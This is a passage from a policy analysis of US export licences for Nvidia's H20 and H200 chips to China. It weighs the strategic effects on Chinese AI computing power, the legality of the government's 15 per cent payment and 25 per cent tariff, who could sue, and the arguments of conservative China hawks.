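All of these benefits require Beijing's cooperation. ITIF took Beijing's September 2025 restrictions on the H20 as a sign that the earlier American ban had been "achieving exactly what China wanted", but lifting that ban had not reopened the market. Within days of the H200 announcement, Sacks acknowledged that China was rejecting the chips, which he attributed to its desire for independence in semiconductors.

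### The case against selling

Critics argue that computing power is the main limit on Chinese AI, and Chinese sources give this some support. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* found that authoritative Chinese commentary openly acknowledges the shortage of high-end chips, and that those who favour buying H200s say China will fall behind without them. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

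The shortage affects research and deployment as well as the final training of a model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, rather than for training or running its public models. A developer with few chips can try fewer ideas and serve fewer of the customers whose payments would fund more chips.

Developers need more than computing power, however, and Chinese companies also get computing power from smuggled chips and rented time in data centres abroad. The more they obtain by those routes, the less each licensed H200 adds. This does not make the H200 harmless, and it is an argument for closing the other routes too.

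Critics also say that Beijing will replace foreign chips whatever Washington does, so American sales won't slow that effort. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Pottinger (2026) cited Xi's October 2025 call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve semiconductor breakthroughs, and the nearly $70 billion that Beijing set aside in December to subsidise the industry.

This point seriously weakens the dependence argument, but it also limits the harm that critics can expect. If Beijing is determined to use Chinese chips, China may buy few H200s and gain little computing power from them. The worst outcome for the United States would be a middle course in which Beijing lets its best AI developers buy H200s for training and requires everyone else to use Huawei. China would get the computing power it most needed, and Huawei would keep most of its customers. The Institute for Progress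 expected something close to this.

The remaining objection is that chips for China could reduce the supply for American buyers. An H200 contains one large logic die and 141 gigabytes of memory, and a B300 contains two large dies and about twice as much memory, so two H200s take up roughly the same manufacturing capacity as one B300. If factories were full, making a million H200s for China would mean about 500,000 fewer B300s for other buyers. Those B300s could together do 14 per cent more 8-bit work than the million H200s, or more than three times as much work if they used 4-bit numbers.

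At 8-bit precision, that loss is about 5 per cent of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. The same million H200s would more than double the computing power that China gets from Huawei that year, so China's gain matters a good deal more than the lost supply. The January rule's certifications about American orders address only the lost supply, and Nvidia already has a reason not to make fewer Blackwells, because they are more profitable.

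### Quantity and timing

The Carnegie Endowment argued that the main question is whether China gets a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. The table below adds different numbers of H200s to Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output and compares each total with Nvidia's output. It counts each H200 as one H100 because the two have the same computing power. The comparison leaves out other chipmakers, smuggling and any loss of Blackwell production.

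| H200s sold to China | Huawei's output plus H200s (millions of H100 equivalents) | Nvidia's output as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 26 |
| 300,000 | 1.18 | 19 |
| 1 million | 1.88 | 12 |
| 2 million | 2.88 | 8 |
| 4 million | 4.88 | 5 |

The January rule would allow a number near the middle of this table. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States. The rule caps sales to China at half of that, or about 1 million. This rules out the most extreme projections from the Institute for Progress, but 1 million chips would still give China more computing power than Huawei's entire production for 2026.

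The number of chips sold also creates a problem for the dependence argument. A few thousand chips would do little for Chinese AI, but they wouldn't keep many developers on CUDA. Selling enough to hold a large part of the Chinese market would also shrink the American lead. Supporters can reply that only a handful of leading developers need to stay with Nvidia, because they would do the most to improve Huawei's software if they switched, though these are also the developers critics least want to supply.

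How much the sales matter depends on how fast AI advances. The Institute for Progress noted that developers may increasingly use AI systems to speed up AI research, in which case a lead in computing power could produce a larger lead in AI. If that happens within a few years, the chips China receives now matter more than Nvidia's market share in the 2030s. If progress is slower, H200s sold in 2026 will be obsolete before the most important systems arrive, and Huawei's long-term health becomes a bigger concern.

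China's chip production should also be much higher by then. Epoch AI calculated that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, up from 880,000 in 2026. Huawei might then have chips to spare, in which case every developer that had stayed with Nvidia would be a sale Huawei had lost.

But the H200 could not keep those developers dependent until 2030. Huawei expects to match the H200's computing power in 2027 and, according to Epoch AI, to come close to the Blackwell B200 with a chip due in late 2028. To keep Chinese developers dependent that long, the United States would have to approve Blackwell chips next, and then their successors.

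## Whether the government may take a share of the sales

Two provisions of American law limit what the government can charge an exporter. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) forbids the government to charge a fee "in connection with" the handling of export licence applications, from submission to decision. The Export Clause of the Constitution forbids Congress to put any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State". Congress could repeal the fee ban, but removing the Export Clause would require a constitutional amendment.

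The 15 per cent payment for the H20 was an informal demand, while the 25 per cent payment for the H200 is an import tariff, so a court could reject the first and still uphold the second.

### What counts as a tax on exports

The framers wrote the Export Clause largely to reassure the southern states, which sold tobacco, rice and other crops abroad and feared that a northern majority in Congress would tax those exports. The Supreme Court has read the clause broadly. As the Congressional Research Service explained, it protects exported goods and the services and activities closely tied to exporting them. The Court struck down a tax on bills of lading, the documents that carriers issue for cargo, because every export shipment needs one. It has also twice struck down taxes on marine insurance for export cargo.

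The second insurance case was *United States v. IBM* (1996). IBM insured products that it shipped to subsidiaries abroad, and some of the insurers were foreign. Federal law taxed premiums paid to foreign insurers at 4 per cent, whether or not the policy covered exports. The government conceded that the Court's first marine insurance decision, *Thames & Mersey* (1915), covered IBM's case, and asked the justices to overrule it. It pointed out that the Court had already relaxed a similar clause restricting the states, allowing them to apply ordinary taxes that did not single out foreign trade. The Court refused, by six votes to two, to do the same for the federal government, so a federal tax on goods in the course of export is invalid even if it applies equally to everything else.

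*United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) tested a different defence, that a charge is a fee for a service. The government charged shippers 0.125 per cent of the value of their cargo to pay for dredging and maintaining harbours. A shoe exporter asked for a refund. The Court agreed that the government may charge exporters for services it gives them, but held unanimously that this charge was a tax, because the value of cargo is a poor measure of how much a shipper uses a harbour. A shipper would owe $125 on a container of shoes worth $100,000 and $12.50 on a container of scrap paper worth $10,000, though both need the same depth of water. The government had to stop collecting the charge on exports but still collects it on imports.

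Exporters do have to pay general taxes. In *Peck & Co. v. Lowe* (1918), the Court upheld the income tax on a company that earned most of its money from exporting. The tax applied to the company's net income from all sources and treated export profits like any others.

### The H20 payment that Nvidia did not make

In December 2026 Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, told House investigators that the company had refused to pay the 15 per cent.

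Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave the first public account after questioning Teter in a closed interview on 2 December. He told MS NOW that "they were trying to do something illegal" and that Teter had objected to the H20 payment (Palmer, 2026, *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony*). Nvidia released a statement after the interview, but it highlighted new measures to improve the company's national security safeguards, according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026).

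The committees published the transcript on 7 December, and it supports Meeks on the H20. Gooding quotes Teter's sworn testimony in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*. The administration had expressed "an intent or expectation" that Nvidia would pay, and Teter had replied that "we're not going to do that because there's no regulation, no statute". He cited the ECRA fee ban and the Constitution. He said Nvidia "didn't pay any 15 percent" on the few H20s it did ship. Nvidia's revenue under the H20 licences was about $60 million, so the government's share would have been about $9 million.

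Teter's evidence changes the legal position. In August 2025 most commentators assumed that Nvidia had made a deal and would pay. If it paid nothing, a court has no payments to order refunded and probably no tax to strike down. Gooding also noted that the testimony does not show that the administration collected anything unlawfully.

The fee ban is slightly different because it forbids charging a fee, and officials come close to doing that when they tell an applicant they expect 15 per cent. The demand also led Nvidia to hold back H20 shipments while it waited for guidance.

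### Could the government have made Nvidia pay?

The legal arguments about the government's 15 per cent share still matter because the administration may seek similar deals in other industries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this deal "the model and the beta test" for them, according to Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales*.

One defence is that the companies agreed to pay. Trump described a bargain, saying that if he granted the licences, he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "to pay us as a country something" (quoted in Dong, 2026, *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*). Ilya Somin, a law professor, rejected this defence in an article for the Cato Institute, arguing that the executive cannot impose an unconstitutional tax just because it has got someone to agree to it. Otherwise, he argued,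 it could demand extra taxes in return for police protection or defence against a foreign attack.

The fee ban strengthens Somin's position. Anyone who pays a fee to get a licence agrees to it in some sense, so an exception for willing payers would cancel the ban. A real gift to the Treasury would be different, because Nvidia could withhold it and keep its licences. Nvidia did withhold the money and still shipped some chips, but officials had presented the payment as part of the deal, and Teter treated it as a demand without legal force.

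Calling the payment a fee does not help either. ECRA bans fees, and under the Export Clause a fee must bear some relation to the service the exporter receives. At the Institute for Progress's price of $11,500 for an H20, 15 per cent comes to $1,725 a chip. A licence for 1,000 chips would cost about $1.7 million and one for 50,000 about $86 million, although officials would do much the same work on both applications. Dong, a former litigator who works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, pointed to *Trafigura Trading v. United States*, in which a federal appeals court said a charge on exports should be judged by whether it depends on their quantity or value and by how closely it matches the services the government provides.

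If the payment is a tax, the president needs authority from Congress to impose it. Dong cited *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974). In that case, the Supreme Court distinguished fees for specific services, which Congress had let agencies charge, from broader charges that raise revenue. The 15 per cent would have gone to the government generally, and nobody claimed it covered the cost of reviewing applications.

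Clark Packard, a trade policy researcher at the Cato Institute, gave Reason several arguments that the deal might survive the Export Clause. The first was that the clause restricts Congress, whereas the president set this charge. But the president has no taxing power of his own. Congress can delegate some of its taxing power to him, but it cannot delegate a power to tax exports, because it has none. Packard also said that a tax imposed by the president raised more basic separation-of-powers problems.

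He also thought that, those problems aside, the deal was probably legal under *Peck*, the income tax case. Somin replied that *Peck* protects only general taxes that treat export income like other income, while this charge applied only to two companies' sales of particular chips to one country. Somin is right about this. The charge also applied to revenue, so Nvidia would have owed it even on chips it sold at a loss.

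Packard's other argument was better. Taiwan's TSMC makes the H20, and if Nvidia ships it to China from there, the chip may not count as an article "exported from any State". Dong accepted that some cases support this reading and that the Supreme Court has never directly decided the question. The argument could have defeated an Export Clause challenge to the H20 payment.

But it would not have defeated a challenge under ECRA. The act covers foreign-made products that contain more than a minimal amount of American content, so Nvidia needs an American licence to send a chip from Taiwan to China. If the company has to apply for a licence, the ban on licence fees applies too.

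Packard therefore only partly defended the payment. He thought it could probably pass one constitutional test but saw a serious problem with another, and he disliked the arrangement as economic policy. The arguments Reason quoted also do not address the fee ban, which is the simplest objection to the H20 payment and the hardest to answer.

### A tariff in place of a fee

An import tariff appears to avoid most of these problems. The president can impose one under Section 232 without relying on a private bargain. The Export Clause does not cover imports. Customs officers collect the money, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on the licence and charges nothing. BIS's January 2026 rule does not mention the 25 per cent.

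The testing requirement brings the H200 through the United States on its way from Taiwan to China, which creates an import that the government can tax. Meeks told MS NOW that after Teter's objection to the H20 payment, the president had "designed a way to get around the Constitution". The remarks by Teter that Gooding quotes do not go as far as Meeks's claim about the president's motive.

Huang and Teter both described bargaining over the rate. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) quotes Huang's evidence that Trump "started at 50 percent", and that Huang suggested 15 but accepted 25 when Trump decided on it. *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports Teter's account that Trump considered rates of 5, 10, 15 and 25 per cent, and that Huang told him 25 per cent would make the sales unviable.

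A Section 232 tariff is supposed to deal with a threat that imports pose to national security. In these accounts, Trump and Huang were discussing how much of the revenue from Chinese sales the government could take before the sales stopped making sense. Presidents often and lawfully hear from companies before setting a tariff, but anyone challenging this one would use these accounts to argue that it is the price of a licence.

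### Does the tariff "adjust" imports?

Section 232 lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the commerce secretary finds that they threaten national security. This power clearly includes charging money, since the Supreme Court upheld licence fees on imported oil under the same law in 1976.

The Court's decision on Trump's emergency tariffs, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, does not change this. On 20 February 2026, the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Somin had represented five small businesses that challenged those tariffs. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Court contrasted the emergency law with Section 232, which does authorise duties. The ruling therefore helps the administration defend the H200 tariff. It makes the legal case for the H20 payment look even weaker, since the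 president had at least cited a statute for the emergency tariffs.

But the Court did not decide whether every charge under Section 232 counts as adjusting imports, and the H200 tariff is an odd case. Trump's proclamation cites the commerce secretary's finding that the United States makes too few chips and depends on foreign suppliers, but it exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, consumer products, industry and the public sector, and lets the secretary add more exemptions. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the tariff would apply to any chip that stayed in the country.

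A tariff on chips that arrive for a test and then leave does little to reduce American dependence on foreign suppliers. The testing rule increases imports, because without it these chips would go straight to China. The Congressional Research Service suggested that a court might see the government as adjusting imports in order to impose a tariff, when the law authorises imposing a tariff in order to adjust imports.

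The timing also looks awkward, because Trump announced the 25 per cent charge two weeks before the secretary sent him the report that was supposed to justify it. He had announced the similar H20 deal months earlier. Section 232 requires the government to publish the report but sets no deadline. As of March 2026 the report did not appear to be public, so outsiders could not check whether it covered chips passing through on their way to China.

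The Congressional Research Service also gave three arguments for the tariff. It might apply to some chips for American use that the exemptions don't cover. Manufacturers could avoid it by making chips for China in the United States, which would encourage domestic production. Courts have also traditionally given presidents some latitude under tariff laws.

The first two points are weak. The exemptions cover nearly every use an American buyer would have for an H200. *Reason* reported in 2025 that TSMC's Arizona plant made only Nvidia's and AMD's newest models, and TSMC would have little incentive to start making an older chip there for a Chinese market that might close again. Judicial deference is more likely to save the tariff, although the Congressional Research Service thought that deference might be weakened by *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told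 judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

### Is the tariff a licence fee?

Even if Section 232 allows the tariff, ECRA may forbid it. The act bans fees "in connection with" licence applications. The Congressional Research Service thought those words might prevent the government from charging for a licence under other laws as well as under ECRA. It found no court decision on what the ban covers.

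Dong argued that the government had only moved where it collects the money, from the licensing office to customs. The tariff and the licensing rule came out a day apart and cover much the same chips. Nvidia has told investors that the tariff follows from its licence terms. Trump also described it as an exchange, saying the government was allowing the exports but "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value".

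The government could read the ban more narrowly. It covers the "submission, processing, or consideration" of an application, all of which are over before an H200 reaches American customs. A company that gets a licence but never ships a chip owes nothing, and one that made H200s in the United States could, in theory, get a licence and export them without paying the tariff.

This reading is possible, but it would make the ban easy to avoid, because the government could process every application for free and then tax whatever the licence allowed. Congress probably would not have chosen words as broad as "in connection with" if it had wanted to ban only a charge for processing applications.

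### Is it a tax on exports?

The tariff also removes the government's best defence under the Export Clause. With the H20, the government could argue that the chips went to China from Taiwan and were never exported from a state, but the January rule requires H200s to go to China from the United States.

The government can reply that the tariff falls on the chip's arrival, before any export. The harbour tax gives this some support, because after *U.S. Shoe* the government could no longer collect it on exports but kept collecting it on imports. However, the harbour tax applies to imports in general, while the H200 tariff applies mainly or entirely to chips going abroad. The Congressional Research Service pointed to older decisions that allow general taxes on goods but not taxes imposed because of the goods' "intended exportation". If Nvidia brings a chip into the country only to send it to China,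 a court might decide that the chip is already in the course of export when it arrives.

Dong relied on *Thames & Mersey*, the 1915 case in which the Court struck down a tax on insurance because insurance was an integral part of exporting goods by sea. The import stage is now just as necessary for an H200, because Nvidia cannot get the easier licence review without it. Dong also cited the Supreme Court's principle that judges should look at how a tax works in practice, not its label.

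The ban on refunds is another argument that Trump designed the chip tariff to tax exports, but a weak one. The ban leaves the cost of the tariff on exported chips, but his Section 232 tariffs on steel and aluminium also rule out refunds.

The administration has not tried to defend the tariff as a fee for testing. That defense would probably fail, because private laboratories do the tests and the government charges a percentage of the chip's value regardless of how long the test takes.

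The Congressional Research Service did not say how a court should rule on Section 232, ECRA or the Export Clause, but Dong called the charge illegal under ECRA and unconstitutional as a tax that Congress had not approved. She first wrote that the payments "may" violate the Export Clause, but later concluded that the H200 charge does. The more cautious wording seems right, because the Export Clause cases involved charges on goods or services that were plainly part of exporting, and no court has dealt with an import duty that the government created for goods on their way to a third country.

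### Whether a court would hear the case

ECRA exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. Dong argued that a court could still act if an agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific, mandatory prohibition. Two earlier challenges to BIS's authority failed because the plaintiffs could not identify such a prohibition, but Dong thinks the fee ban is one.

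This exception fits the H20 payment better than the H200 tariff. A direct demand for 15 per cent of sales is close to what the ban describes. To apply the ban to the tariff, a judge would first have to decide that a customs duty under one law is a fee for a licence under another. The government could argue that a point that needs so much interpretation is not plain.

Constitutional claims do not face the same obstacle. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a former CIA employee to bring constitutional claims even though the law left his dismissal to the agency director's judgement. The government could still ask judges to stay out of a matter of national security, but Dong argued that a lawsuit could challenge the payment without challenging BIS's technical judgement about the chips.

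### Who could sue

A plaintiff also needs standing, the legal right to bring the case. It must show that it has suffered or will soon suffer a specific harm, that the government's action caused the harm, and that a court can remedy it.

Nvidia and AMD have the simplest claim because they owe the money. But Somin pointed out in 2025 that they had apparently decided to accept the deal rather than risk losing the Chinese market again, and might also fear retaliation from the White House. A company that defeated the H200 tariff would run the same risks. Huang told the House investigators that he would like a lower rate but appreciated the chance to sell in China. He added that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25 per cent on Blackwell chips too.

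Dong identified many other potential plaintiffs. The table lists the main ones and what each would have to show about the licences.

| Possible plaintiff | Claimed harm | Would the licences continue without the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chipmakers, such as Huawei | Sales lost to Nvidia and AMD | No |
| Cloud companies with Chinese customers | Customers buy chips and stop renting | No |
| American AI developers | Stronger Chinese competitors | No |
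| Nvidia's customers outside China | Higher prices or longer waits | No |
| Chinese buyers of the chips | A higher price because of the charge | Yes |
| States that tax Nvidia's profits | Less profit to tax | Yes |

The last column shows that the plaintiffs on the list rely on conflicting predictions about whether the chip sales would continue without the charge. The sales harm competitors and American customers, who therefore have to argue that the government granted the licences in return for the money and would withdraw them without it. The charge harms Chinese buyers and state governments, but removing it helps them only if the sales continue. Each plaintiff needs only one of these predictions to be right, but a court that accepted one would have trouble accepting the other.

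The evidence from December 2026 affects the two payments differently. Nvidia shipped some H20s without paying the 15 per cent, so it is hard to argue that those licences depended on the money. Since nobody paid, no state lost tax revenue to the charge, and very few people have a reason to sue over the H20. For the H200, Huang's account of the bargaining makes it easier to argue that the licences depended on the payment.

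Competitors would still need to show a loss, and China has bought so few H200s that an American cloud company would struggle to name a customer that had left because of them. Until large numbers of H200s reach China, the company would have to rely on future losses, and a court would ask how likely those losses were and how soon they would come.

The states have a more concrete argument, though the sums are small. Most states tax a company's profits in proportion to its sales there:

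State tax = state rate × net income × (sales in the state ÷ sales everywhere)

Suppose Nvidia pays $100 million in H200 tariffs and makes 10 per cent of its sales in California, where the tax rate is 8.84 per cent. Its taxable income would fall by $100 million, and California would lose 8.84 per cent of $10 million, or $884,000. Dong wrote that the Supreme Court accepts a direct loss of specific tax revenue as grounds for standing. Nvidia has also said that it passed none of the tariff on to buyers, so the tariff reduces its profits. Any claim by Chinese buyers is weaker because they have not been paying more.

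However, a state that sued and won could collect less than before, because if the administration then stopped the licences, Nvidia would lose all its profit on those sales. California might still sue on principle.

Most of the other possible plaintiffs have reasons not to sue. American AI developers and cloud companies depend on Nvidia for chips and on the federal government for permits and contracts. Huawei would have to ask an American court to protect its sales in China. Dong also suggested the Semiconductor Industry Association, but Nvidia and AMD are members, and they want the licences.

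Dong and Somin disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Dong was discussing who would be able to sue and Somin was asking who would be willing. Dong wrote in January 2026 that "the path to the courthouse is clear". Somin, writing about the H20 deal in 2025, also thought that competitors or states might have standing, though he found the Supreme Court's rules on standing unclear.

In January 2026, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware for access to its records, claiming that ECRA bars the government from requiring payment in connection with a licence. This was the only lawsuit that the Congressional Research Service described in March 2026, and it did not ask a court to stop the payments. Delaware law allows shareholders to inspect records to investigate possible wrongdoing, and they often do so before suing a company's directors. Such a suit could hold the directors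 liable for agreeing to an unlawful charge, but it would not cancel the tariff. Teter's testimony would also help the directors against a claim over the H20, since he said that Nvidia had refused to pay.

Congress could settle part of the dispute without a lawsuit. It could amend ECRA to specify whether the fee ban covers tariffs and other indirect charges, or amend Section 232 to exclude goods that enter the country only for re-export. It could also approve the arrangement, although no statute could make the tariff legal if a court found it to be a tax on exports. The Congressional Research Service concluded that if nobody with standing sues, Congress's response may determine in practice whether the president can make deals like this one.

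## Conservative China hawks

Conservative China hawks objected to the H20 sales two weeks before Trump confirmed that the government wanted a share of the revenue. They later criticised the 15 per cent charge too, but most would have wanted the sales stopped even without it.

### The July 2025 letter

Twenty national security specialists and former officials wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 28 July 2025, urging him to keep the H20 out of China. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an AI policy advocacy group, organised and published the letter. The group's president, Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, signed first.

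Many of the other signatories came from hawkish or conservative institutions. They included Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser; Craig Singleton and Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD); and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute. Oren Cass also signed, as did David Feith and Liza Tobin, who had worked on the National Security Council. Cass founded American Compass, a conservative group that rejects free-market orthodoxy and wants policy to rebuild American industry. Nobody from the Heritage Foundation or the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) signed.

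The signatories did not speak for their employers. Michael Brown of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation signed, for example, but the foundation later argued that the H20 ban had given China what it wanted.

The signatories called the H20 a "potent accelerator" of China's most advanced AI. They argued that Nvidia had built it for inference and that it was better at inference than the H100, which the US government already barred from China. They expected the Chinese military to use both the chips and the models that ran on them, because Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" puts commercial technology to military use.

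They also worried that making H20s would reduce the supply of Blackwell chips, which American companies were waiting for. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, which use many of the same components and factories as Blackwell chips. They thought the reversal would weaken export controls in general, because China might ask for more concessions, and so might any of the 24 other countries that needed a licence for such chips.

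The point about inference is sound, since the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The supply argument was weaker in July 2025 because Nvidia still had a large stock of H20s from before the ban. Selling those did not reduce the supply for American buyers, although making more would have. The military argument rested mainly on what the signatories expected, and on a US official's allegation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was helping China's armed forces.

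The letter ended by calling the H20 a matter of national security and "not a question of trade", although Lutnick had already said the chip was part of a deal over magnets.

### The case against the chips

Pottinger and Tobin developed the argument in *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI*, published in The Free Press on 11 August 2025. They cited procurement records, which Business Insider first examined, of the Chinese military's attempts to buy Nvidia chips for weapons, including robotic dogs. These records are better evidence than the letter offered, but they don't show that the military had put H20s into weapons.

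Pottinger and Tobin spent most of the article disputing the idea that sales would make China dependent on American technology. Lutnick had said that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Pottinger and Tobin cited Nortel and Lucent, two Western telecoms companies that bet heavily on China. Chinese firms such as Huawei absorbed their expertise, took their Chinese customers and then beat them abroad. In *Giving China Chips Derails Trump Decoupling*, Sobolik listed similar complaints of stolen technology in self-driving cars, cranes and semiconductors.

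The comparison is imperfect because Nortel also suffered from an accounting scandal and a collapse in telecoms spending, and because a company that sells finished chips gives away less know-how than one that shares its engineering. But the examples show that a large share of the Chinese market in one decade does not guarantee customers in the next, and Lutnick's argument depends on something close to that guarantee.

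The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, also opposed the H200 sales. *Don't Feed the Beast* (Smith, 2025), published the day Trump announced the approval, called the proposed sales a "colossal mistake". In October, Jeff Smith and a colleague had argued that it made little sense to strengthen China's AI industry when American firms were short of chips. Smith also said in The Daily Signal that Washington would have to reconsider the controls if China could make competitive chips at a comparable scale and reliability. China is still far from that, above all on scale.

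Pottinger argued against the sales before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026, in testimony published by FDD as *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). He compared selling H200s to selling China the technology that keeps American nuclear submarines quiet. He called the Commerce Department's conditions "a valiant effort, but not nearly enough" and asked Congress to reverse the policy.

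With the submarine comparison, Pottinger assumed much of what he needed to prove. Submarine propulsion has one military purpose, while an H200 can run a shopping site or a weapons simulation, and Chinese firms already had other AI chips. His more useful evidence came from Chinese engineers. Four days before the hearing, Alibaba's Lin Junyang had said that a Chinese company had at most a 20 per cent chance of leading the world in AI within five years, citing the shortage of computing power.

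At the same hearing, Cass accused the industry of contradicting itself by arguing both that American technology can lock in the Chinese market for good and that China is catching up so fast that American firms should make money while they can. The two arguments can both hold if they refer to different periods, but Nvidia can't rely on both at once, because customers have little reason to stay dependent on a supplier once they can buy something as good at home. American Compass's *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* calls for a ban on selling China advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them.

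AEI is better known for free-market economics, but its foreign policy scholars have also been critical. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". Their complaint covers more than licensed sales, since a Chinese company doesn't need a licence to use a loophole.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has focused on Jensen Huang. In Transformer's *Not everyone's happy about Jensen Huang's direct line to Trump*, published in March 2026, he called Huang "an agent of influence for the CCP" (Chinese Communist Party). The article noted that there is no evidence that Huang is a foreign agent. In the quoted remarks, Bannon discussed Huang's power over the administration but not the 25 per cent charge.

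Most of these critics supported Trump's earlier policy on China, and they tended to blame people other than Trump for the sales. Pottinger and Tobin wrote that Trump's advisers, including Huang, had talked him out of his own ban. Smith said he trusted Trump to refuse the H200. Cass began his testimony with two sentences about denying computing power to foreign adversaries, then told the committee he had copied them from the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. This approach lets a president change course without admitting a mistake, but it is hard to reconcile with Trump's account that he negotiated the price himself.

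### Putting a price on a security control

The hawks objected to the payment mainly because it made a security rule look negotiable. Tobin told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that companies could now "pay a fee and get rid of" restrictions on sensitive technology. Singleton said in Export Compliance Daily's *US-Nvidia Chip Revenue-Sharing Deal Is 'as Clear as Mud,' Former Official Says* that the deal "turns export controls into a toll".

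US companies lose sales under export controls, and so do allied countries when Washington persuades them to adopt similar rules. The usual justification is that the sales are too dangerous to allow at any price. Once the government accepts 15 per cent of H20 revenue, that justification no longer works for the H20, and others can reasonably ask what percentage would get the next chip approved.

Singleton was particularly concerned about allies. The United States had been urging them not to sell advanced technology to China, then approved sales by an American company, and he expected them to hedge in response. The Netherlands and Japan matter most here because their companies make equipment that Chinese chip factories need. A Dutch minister has a harder time defending lost exports at home if Washington is taking a cut of Nvidia's sales to China.

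In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *How Trump's China Chips Gambit Could Backfire*, Peter Mattis, president of the Jamestown Foundation and another signatory of the July letter, worried that officials in Beijing would ask "how far can we push?" Pottinger and Tobin noted reports that Chinese officials were already pressing for access to high-bandwidth memory.

The payment was only part of what made the controls look negotiable to Beijing. Exchanging H20s for magnets would have had much the same effect even if Nvidia had owed nothing. Before they knew of any payment, the July signatories had warned that China would seek more concessions. Companies, more than China, learn from the charge that they can pay for permission to sell controlled goods.

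Later events partly support the hawks. In August 2025 Trump suggested he might allow sales of a Blackwell chip for 30 to 50 per cent of the revenue, and in December he approved the H200 for 25 per cent. FDD's Burnham (2025) called the H200 deal a concession that set a harmful precedent for future negotiations. But Trump kept Blackwell off the Chinese market, and in November 2026 his administration moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. The evidence on allies is thinner. In June 2026 Feith told the Senate Banking Committee that talks with allies over chipmaking equipment had not yet produced results, but he didn't blame the Nvidia payment.

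Sobolik objected to the charge for a different reason, telling the Daily Caller News Foundation that it gave the executive branch "an interest in selling very precious American AI technology to China". The financial interest is small. Even if Nvidia had sold H20s at its highest forecast rate all year, the government would have received about $3 billion, compared with annual federal revenue of about $5 trillion. The political incentive may be larger, since a White House spokesman told the same outlet that the administration was finding "novel ways of raising historic revenue".

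Conservatives who care more about markets than about China disliked the payment for another reason. National Review's *Nvidia, AMD & Beijing* attacked the deal as corporatism, in which companies and the government trade favours. That objection would apply equally to a charge on exports of washing machines, whereas the hawks' objection depends on the chips being dangerous.

### Conservatives who defended the sales

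Other conservatives welcomed the H20 decision. Sobolik was replying to a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed of 18 July 2025 in which Aaron Ginn urged Washington not to surrender China's AI market. The Free Press had also run an article by Richard Vigilante that took the opposite side from Pottinger and Tobin.

Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, defended the chip sales, saying that Trump had approved them after "very, very careful scrutiny", according to California Insider's *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism*. Trump and his allies defended the payment by arguing that the government could reasonably share in the success of American companies abroad.

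The two sides also disagreed about whether China could already match the H20. The White House spokesman said that Chinese competitors were already available, while Singleton said that the H20 "leapfrogs anything that China can build on its own". Huawei's 910C did compete with the H20 in training, as the spokesman claimed, but the H20 was ahead in inference, as Singleton claimed. Singleton's claim also covered only chips that China could build without foreign help, and Huawei relied on foreign parts for many of its chips.

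Defenders of the sales also wanted the United States to beat China, and David Sacks judged success by how much of the world used American chips. Feith disputed that measure in his testimony. He argued that the United States should also count its cloud services, AI models and applications, and that a bigger American share of chip sales in China could hurt all of these by strengthening their Chinese competitors. He rejected the idea that a conservative who wants light regulation at home must also favour exports to China, saying that the United States would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union.

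In September 2025, Huang said on a podcast that "China hawk" was "a badge of shame". Transformer reported that the remark dismayed several people in and around the White House. The Vandenberg Coalition, a hawkish foreign policy group, replied that it was proud of the label.

### The campaign against the AI OVERWATCH Act

By January 2026 the hawks wanted Congress to intervene, and several supported the AI OVERWATCH Act. Cass called it "an important step forward" at the hearing on 14 January. A week later FDD Action, FDD's advocacy arm, endorsed it in *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

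FDD Action warned that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Three million chips is about three times what the January rule would probably have allowed, although officials could raise the limit without asking Congress. FDD Action also wanted American customers to have priority, and it compared the bill to the review of arms sales that Congress has carried out since 1976. It did not mention the 25 per cent charge in its endorsement.

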